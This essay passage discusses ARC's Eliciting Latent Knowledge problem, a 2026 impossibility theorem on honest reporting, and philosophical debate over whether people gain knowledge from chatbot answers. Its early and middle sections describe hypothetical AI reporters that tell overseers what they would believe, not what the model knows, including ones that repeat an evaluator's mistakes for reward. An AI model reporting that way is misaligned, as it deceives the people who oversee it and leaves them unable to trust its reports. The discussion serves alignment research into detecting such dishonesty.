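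Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) contest, which drew 197 proposals, tried to use this difference in training. They suggested rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, even if the footage stays the same. ARC replied with a counterexample, a reporter that uses the predictor's state only as a source of random numbers. It randomly picks one of the situations that a person would consider compatible with the footage and answers as if that one were real, so its answers vary but do not depend on what happened to the diamond. Sensitivity requires the answer to change when the fact does, and people cannot directly reward that when they do not know the fact.

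### When a model counts as knowing

None of this explains what it means for the predictor to know that the diamond is gone. ARC has no formal definition, but it does offer working criteria. Suppose a model gives answer A to a question when a different answer, A′, is better. Christiano and colleagues take the following, together, as strong evidence that it knew A′ was better:

1. The question is unambiguously about something in the real world, Z.
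2. A and A′ are very different answers.
3. Z has observable effects that people roughly understand.
4. The model understands how people use the relevant words, and would answer correctly where people could judge Z for themselves.
5. Z matters to the task the model was trained for, so that the best output depends on it.
6. Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with Z, and this correlation is what makes the model more accurate at its task.
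7. On this particular input, thanks to the same feature, the model's output is much more accurate than it would have been if A had been the better answer.

Suppose the thief leaves a glass copy of the diamond that catches the light slightly differently, though no person would notice. The predictor forecasts the glint correctly because part of its computation registers the swap. If the real diamond had stayed, the forecast would have been wrong. The predictor therefore meets the criteria, and a reporter that says the diamond is still there withholds something the predictor knows.

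The sixth criterion is a looser version of Goldman's causal account. ARC requires only that the computation correlate with the fact and that this correlation cause the model's success, whereas Goldman requires a causal link between the fact and the belief. The looser condition suits a model that makes predictions, because a future theft cannot cause a present calculation, although the planned actions can lead to both the theft and the calculation.

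The seventh resembles sensitivity, but ARC asks whether the same output would have been less accurate if the fact had been different, not whether the output would have changed. If L(o, w) is the error of output o in situation w, the seventh criterion requires that

**L(o, actual situation) is much lower than L(o, situation in which A is the better answer).**

This criterion excludes the simplest kind of Gettier case. When a fake picture hides the room from the camera, a forecast of the footage is equally accurate whether or not the diamond is there, so its accuracy is no evidence that the predictor knows the diamond is there. On a strict reading, though, the predictor also doesn't know that the diamond is gone when a thief has taken it, because the footage doesn't depend on that either. The predictor would still count as knowing about the fake picture, because without it the camera would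 have shown an empty pedestal, and knowing about the picture would be enough for the owners to reject the plan.

Other Gettier cases meet all seven criteria. Suppose the predictor also receives readings from a weight sensor under the pedestal. In training, a drop in weight nearly always meant that someone had swapped the diamond for a lighter glass copy, so the predictor learned to forecast the copy's glint whenever the weight fell. One day the sensor jams at a low reading just as a thief happens to swap the diamond. The predictor's computation correctly registers a swap, and the forecast glint is correct. The feature that registers swaps is robustly correlated with them and explains the model's usual success, and the forecast would have been wrong had the diamond stayed. But because the sensor was stuck, the predictor would have registered a swap even if none had happened. ARC's test of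 accuracy misses this problem, which a sensitivity test would catch.

### How much depends on the definition

Christiano and colleagues at ARC do not offer the criteria as necessary conditions, and they concede that a case might meet them all without being knowledge. Until someone solves the problem, they leave the final decision to human judgment, which they admit is unsatisfactory. They defend this approach by arguing that the training methods proposed so far fail even in cases where the definition makes no difference. For example, if the predictor forecasts a convincing fake and the reporter says that the real diamond is still there, the reporter has failed on any reasonable account of knowledge.

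This is a good defence when the goal is to find failures. Even in the jammed-sensor case, a reporter's answer that "the diamond is still there" would be false and would contradict the predictor's own information, whether or not that information counts as knowledge. The definition of knowledge would matter more if a method passed every clear test and people had to decide whether to rely on it.

ARC's borderline cases resemble Gettier's. In one, people think that bad air, or "miasma", causes flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party, a reporter can reasonably say that miasma was present, since that is their word for whatever makes people fall ill together. But if someone poisoned the guests one by one, the same pattern of illness arose "by coincidence", and the reporter should not blame miasma. In another case, someone replaces a chair with an identical one between 7:05 and 7:06. It would be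 wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it.

In both cases the appearance is normal but the explanation is not, and ARC wants a reporter to reveal the difference. Asking for an explanation also helps with the vault. If the picture is fake but the diamond is still there, both reporters would answer "yes" to "Is the diamond there?" If asked "Why does the screen show a diamond?", the direct translator would mention the fake picture, while the human simulator would say that the camera is pointing at a diamond.

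### Different concepts and convenient interpretations

ARC's criteria assume that a question about the diamond corresponds to something in the model's computation. Critics argue that unless the predictor has something like the concept of a diamond, people have no natural way to distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, and the problem cannot be solved. ARC itself considers translating between different concepts, which it calls ontology identification, a crucial part of the problem.

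Still, a correct translation can exist without a shared concept. ARC illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. Some patterns behave like objects, such as a five-cell pattern that travels diagonally. A predictor could model every cell and have no concept of the travelling object, yet the state of the cells would still determine whether one was at a given place. Getting training to find the translation is difficult. A direct translator has to contain the full cell pattern for each kind of object, and for large objects these patterns could be more complicated than the rules people use to reason about them. Training that favours simple reporters could then favour the human simulator.

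A further worry comes from logic, where a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which specifies what its words refer to. Training rewards any interpretation that links words to the predictor's internal state and makes people's answers true, and a large network may allow many. Under one, "diamond" could refer to the predictor's record of diamonds, and under another, to its record of diamond-shaped images on the screen. Under the second, "The diamond is there" stays true after the theft as long as the screen still shows a diamond.

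More varied examples would expose many of these misreadings, but not a reporter that predicted what people would say and then constructed an interpretation to fit. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. This is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that the method fails, because a particular network may be unable to supply such an interpretation, and training may not find one. One suggested remedy is to train the reporter on the findings of researchers who study how networks work internally, so that its answers have to be consistent with the predictor's actual structure. Christiano and colleagues warn that where human concepts correspond to very complicated features of the network, a reporter could report the structure those researchers were looking for even if it isn't there.

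### The impossibility theorem of 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn ARC's argument about the two reporters into a theorem. They set aside differences in concepts by assuming that the AI system's model of the world has the same variables as the world itself, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. The system is also never mistaken about what it observes. An answer y about a variable Y is honest if it is the system's own best guess, that is, if

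**Pr(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the system observes)**

for every alternative ŷ, with the probabilities taken from the system's own model. During training, an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. An evaluation simulator is a system that gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. It is ARC's human simulator, except that the evaluator need not be a person.

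The theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, and that the training strategy is indifferent between all systems that perform optimally in training. Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. A system that aims to give the true answer and one that aims to match the evaluator give the same answers while the evaluator is right, so an indifferent strategy may produce either. Their answers differ when the evaluator is wrong, as when the vault's camera is fake and the diamond is gone.

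A companion theorem covers the case where the system can learn to predict the mistakes its evaluator makes in training. Under some technical conditions, every system that performs optimally in training is then dishonest, because repeating the evaluator's mistakes earns more reward than correcting them.

The title overstates the main theorem, which shows only that training *may* produce the wrong system and depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. The theorem doesn't cover strategies that favour the honest system on some basis other than its answers in training. Friedl and colleagues suggest using feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings. ARC had already looked for ways to favour the honest system in 2021, for instance by penalising reporters that were complicated or slow, although it found counterexamples to the simple versions. The theorem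 therefore rules out a guarantee based on behaviour alone, but not the kind of solution ARC was seeking.

It also concerns something weaker than knowledge. A system that gives sunshine a probability of 60%, and rain and fog 20% each, is honest if it says that the sun is shining. If the sun is shining, the answer is true, but the evidence only made it probable. Friedl and colleagues prove, again under technical conditions, that honest answers and true answers coincide for sufficiently capable systems, but only where the system's observations determine the answer with probability 1. That standard rules out Gettier cases, but it also excludes most of what people ordinarily count as knowledge. When the observations leave any uncertainty, a fully honest reporter can pass on a Gettier case. If the weight sensor jams just as the thief swaps the diamond, the reporter would tell the owners that the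 diamond is gone, which is the predictor's best guess but is true only by coincidence.

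## Whether a person knows what a chatbot told them

Most people who consult a chatbot care less about whether it knows the answer than about whether they will know it themselves. Suppose three people ask when the Tay Bridge in Scotland collapsed, and each gets the correct answer, 1879:

- Asha's chatbot has given her several wrong dates this week. She has noticed this, but she believes the new date anyway.
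- Ben's chatbot has given him accurate answers with real sources for months. This time it invents a newspaper report of the disaster, which happens to carry the right year.
- Carla's chatbot is usually accurate too, and it takes the date from a good encyclopedia article. But it is erratic on this question. If she had worded it differently, or just asked again, it could easily have picked out 1878, the year the bridge opened.

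Ben is in a standard Gettier case because his trust is reasonable but his belief is true only by coincidence. Asha lacks adequate justification, so she has made a lucky guess. Carla resembles Henry among the fake barns, since she is right for a good reason but a slightly different attempt would have misled her. Philosophers who think knowledge requires safety will deny that she knows the date, while those who think Henry knows will probably say she does too.

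### "One big Gettier case"

In an essay for VentureBeat, Hunter Kallay and Kristina Gehrman of the University of Tennessee call true AI content "one big Gettier case". They compare people who learn something from a chatbot to Dharmottara's traveller. The chatbot's statement is like the mirage, and the evidence for it that probably exists somewhere in the training data is like the water under the rock. They hold that this evidence plays no part in producing the statement.

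The comparison fits Ben, but by the essay's own argument, users are often in Asha's position. Kallay and Gehrman say that people cannot tell whether a chatbot's claims meet their standards of justification unless it can explain its reasoning, and that its explanations provide no justification. If that leaves users without justification, their true beliefs are lucky guesses. A Gettier case requires the user's trust to be reasonable, for instance because the chatbot has a good record.

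The mirage would also have looked the same if the ground had been dry, whereas a chatbot's answer about the Tay Bridge usually depends on what happened. The bridge fell in 1879, people wrote this down, and the model learned the date from their writing. If it had fallen in 1880, the texts would have given that year, and the model probably would have too. Kallay and Gehrman accept that a model with good training data will quite likely produce true statements, which would be hard to explain if the evidence in that data had no influence on the model's output.

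The point about explanations is stronger. A model's stated reasons may differ from whatever produced its answer, so someone who believes the answer because of those reasons may be relying on a falsehood, as Smith did. Someone who relies only on the chatbot's track record avoids this problem.

### Pritchard's argument from safety

Pritchard reaches a similarly broad conclusion without presenting the cases as Gettier's. His argument concerns luck more generally. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues as follows:

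1. People should rely on something only if the result they want from it is safe, meaning that it could not easily fail to happen.
2. A high success rate does not make a result safe.
3. Knowledge also requires safety.
4. Generative AI is usually right but could easily be wrong.
5. Therefore generative AI is untrustworthy, and nobody gains knowledge just by trusting it.

To separate safety from reliability, Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails on every jump because of a design flaw. He says nobody should trust it, despite its high success rate. Skydivers carry a reserve parachute because the two could not easily fail together. The example does not fully separate safety from reliability, since a 1% chance of death is a good reason to refuse the jump even without a design flaw.

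Pritchard's lottery example works better. He argues that the enormous odds against a ticket don't let its owner know it has lost, because only a few balls would have had to fall differently for it to win. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, because such newspapers take care to print the right numbers. A misprint may well be more likely than a jackpot, so the odds alone cannot explain the difference. Pritchard adds that if a friend tore up your ticket after merely thinking about the odds, you would be appalled and would say they didn't know it had lost.

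Pritchard argues that generative AI could easily be wrong because it hallucinates, sometimes even inventing sources. Chatbots usually withdraw such statements as soon as a user objects, which he takes to show that they are indifferent to truth. A human expert who makes a mistake was at least trying to be accurate, and a liar would be more likely to stand by the lie. He also notes that an AI system may describe one picture correctly and get another completely wrong, even though the two differ only slightly in their pixels and look identical to people.

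But a source can be indifferent to truth and still be safe. A thermometer has no concern for truth, yet people learn the temperature from it because a working thermometer could not easily be wrong. Pritchard himself compares generative AI to a thermometer when he argues that it has no beliefs. Whether a chatbot is a safe source depends on how easily it errs on the question at hand, and an invented citation in one answer does not show that another answer could easily have been wrong.

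Pritchard could reply that safety applies to the method, as he says about arithmetic, and that the method here is trusting generative AI. But one could also describe the method as asking one particular model about well-known historical dates, which might produce far fewer errors. His argument does not settle how narrowly to describe the method. Reliabilists have the same difficulty, which epistemologists call the generality problem.

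### The right answer for the right reason

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, also argues that accuracy is not enough, using the example of a system that detects Covid from chest X-rays. The system succeeds partly by using the space above patients' shoulders, which differed between the two collections of images in its training data. A correct diagnosis from it looks like a Gettier case, but Vandenburgh notes that a person who reads a stopped clock is using a good method and has bad luck with their surroundings, while the Covid detector's method itself depends on luck.

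Vandenburgh therefore prefers a comparison with purely statistical evidence, as in the Blue Bus case. A bus causes a crash, and one company runs 80% of the buses in the city. A court that held the company liable on that basis alone would probably be right, but the figure has no direct bearing on whose bus it was. Similarly, if 2% of patients have a disease, a system that never diagnoses it will be right 98% of the time without detecting a single case. Beliefs formed in either way are merely probable, like the belief about the lottery ticket.

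Many chatbot answers are more closely connected to the facts than the 80% figure is. That figure would be the same whichever company's bus had crashed, but an answer that comes from historical records would probably be different if the history had been different.

What Vandenburgh asks for is robustness, so that the system would still be right in similar situations. Relying on an irrelevant feature does not always prevent this. Suppose a system must report whether x is 0 or 1, and also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 as well. It calculates

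**z = x + 0.3xy**

and answers "1" if z is above 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0, and when x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3. The irrelevant number affects the calculation but never the answer, which is always correct.

Robustness also depends on where people use the system. A detector that mistakes SARS for Covid may be safe in a hospital with hardly any SARS patients. In a hospital with many, even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead. Vandenburgh likewise says that images altered to fool a system prevent knowledge only where people are likely to encounter them, just as the possibility of barn façades does not stop people from recognising barns where façades are rare. This weakens Pritchard's evidence from nearly identical pictures, which shows that errors are possible but not that they could easily happen in ordinary use.

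### Testimony without belief

Pritchard has a separate objection to trusting a chatbot as one would trust a person. A trustworthy informant presents what they believe, and he thinks generative AI believes nothing. But people can apparently learn from a speaker who does not believe what they say. Jennifer Lackey's example is a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution accurately because her job requires it. Pritchard agrees that her pupils can and should rely on what she teaches, though he thinks they would feel betrayed if they found out she did not believe it. Iizuka (2024) explains in *Taking It Not at Face Value* that Lackey requires testimony to be reliable but does not require the speaker to know that it is true.

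A chatbot that repeats well-established facts is like this teacher. One that sometimes makes things up is more like the people Vandenburgh describes, who say what they know 90% of the time and invent the other 10%. Vandenburgh thinks nobody should trust such people.

Lackey herself holds that only people can give testimony. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, agrees, because he thinks a testifier must have intentions, bear responsibility for what they say and be a proper object of trust. He also does not treat a chatbot's answer as an instrument reading, because theories of instruments deal with indicators such as fuel gauges, not sentences. He proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs", for beliefs that come from a non-human source in ordinary language. Christopher Green does accept machine testimony, because a belief that a listener gets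 from a machine can have the same content, come from the same ability and feel the same as one from a person. Iizuka points out that Freiman gives no conditions under which technology-based beliefs are justified or count as knowledge.

Whether chatbot answers count as testimony affects whether a new user is justified in believing them. Some philosophers think people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless something suggests it is wrong, while others require positive evidence. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues warn in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that chatbot answers look like testimony but are not, so people may trust them too readily. If the entitlement to believe others does not extend to chatbots, a person who knows nothing about a chatbot's record may have no justification for believing it. Such a person who relied on Ben's invented newspaper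 report would be making a lucky guess.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, emphasizes reliable transmission and uses Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which requires a reliable process, and reflective knowledge, which also requires a grasp of the reasons. Language models can reliably pass on information that people have already justified, but they cannot justify it themselves. If animal knowledge is enough, Carla may know when the bridge fell even though she could easily have received a wrong answer. But reliability alone does not explain why Ben lacks knowledge, because his chatbot is also reliable.

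On this view, relying on others is acceptable. Commuters can cross bridges without understanding structural engineering because engineers have done the work. Hila counts only reflective knowledge as knowledge in the full sense, and worries that professionals will also start accepting reliable answers without understanding them. Fewer people would then be able to check or improve what everyone else relies on.

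### How easily chatbots are wrong

Researchers can repeat questions and vary them slightly to partly test Pritchard's claim that generative AI could easily be wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did this with 18 models and 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, made up of an original and three variants with different wording, objects or layout but the same underlying logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model passes a family only if it answers each question correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

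The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of families on average. The family pass rate is closer to a measure of safety than ordinary accuracy is, because asking again or changing an unimportant detail creates a nearby situation in which the user might have received a wrong answer.

The two figures also show that the leading models' errors were concentrated in a minority of families. If a model had a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, it would pass a family only 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% of the time, and the leading models did much better than that. In most families they answered every question correctly, so a user who trusted them could not easily have gone wrong, at least under these variations. In the other families, a user who got a correct answer was in Carla's position.

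The exam probably overstates how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It also provides little evidence about how often models invent facts and sources. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image, and that visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, but few would conclude from their mistakes that people cannot know how many mugs are in a picture.

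Models differ widely. Faisal gives the share of families passed as 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest model. The subject matters too. In *CIVI* (2026), a test of AI search agents on civic information, people answered 92.7% of a set of 150 questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model on that set, scored 77.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 61.3%. Someone who knew Claude Sonnet 4.6's score and still believed its answer to such a question would be closer to Asha than to Carla. Repeating 410 of the test's questions three times changed a model's overall accuracy by only about two points on average, but the model may not have got the same questions right each time.

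Pritchard's verdict is therefore too broad if it covers every model and every question. Trusting a model on a question can meet the safety condition if the model answers correctly however and whenever someone asks, but if its answers vary, a belief based on a correct one may still be unsafe. Users often cannot tell whether a model is consistently right on a question. Heersmink and colleagues note that models may be less reliable on subjects their training data barely cover, and that users generally do not know what the data contain. An externalist can say that a user knows the answer even without being able to tell whether the model is reliable, while an internalist will want the user to have some reason to think it is reliable on that subject.

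### Checking the answer

Pritchard denies knowledge only to people who believe something solely because generative AI produced it. Someone who looks out for hallucinations and checks the answer can still come to know it. If Ben searched for the newspaper report, he would discover that it does not exist. He could then look up the date in an encyclopedia and base his belief on that.

Simply judging whether an answer sounds right is a weaker check. Iizuka models a user who accepts some of an AI system's statements and ignores the rest. If a is the share of its statements that are true, and b is the user's chance of judging a statement correctly, then

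**share of accepted statements that are true = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))**.

If 60% of a chatbot's statements are true and the user correctly judges both true and false statements 90% of the time, about 93% of the statements the user accepts are true. If the user can only guess, the figure stays at 60%. Iizuka warns that the skills people use to judge one another may not work on AI. Even the 93% figure measures reliability, which Pritchard would not accept as safety.

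People who know little about a subject are often the ones asking about it, and they have the most trouble judging the answer. In March 2023 ChatGPT told Heersmink and colleagues that Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa in 1815. A user who did not know when Leonardo lived could not have spotted the error from the answer alone, though the first ten results of a web search all gave the correct date.

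Mathematics has a much stronger check in Lean, a computer program that verifies each step of a proof written in its formal language. Among recent advances, Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified progress by OpenAI on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and a Lean formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. A model that writes a correct proof might easily have written a faulty one, but Lean would have rejected it, so Lean serves the same purpose as Pritchard's reserve parachute.

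As with sums, safety has to apply to the method rather than to the single belief. Someone who believes every theorem a model outputs could easily come to believe a false one. That could not easily happen to someone who believes only the theorems that have been verified in Lean.

Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement in Lean means the same as the theorem in the accompanying paper. Suppose a usually careful team gets this translation wrong, and Lean verifies a proof of a slightly different statement. If the theorem in the paper happens to be true anyway, a reader who trusts the team and the check is in a Gettier case, because the reader's belief in the theorem is justified and true, but the verified proof is not a proof of that theorem.
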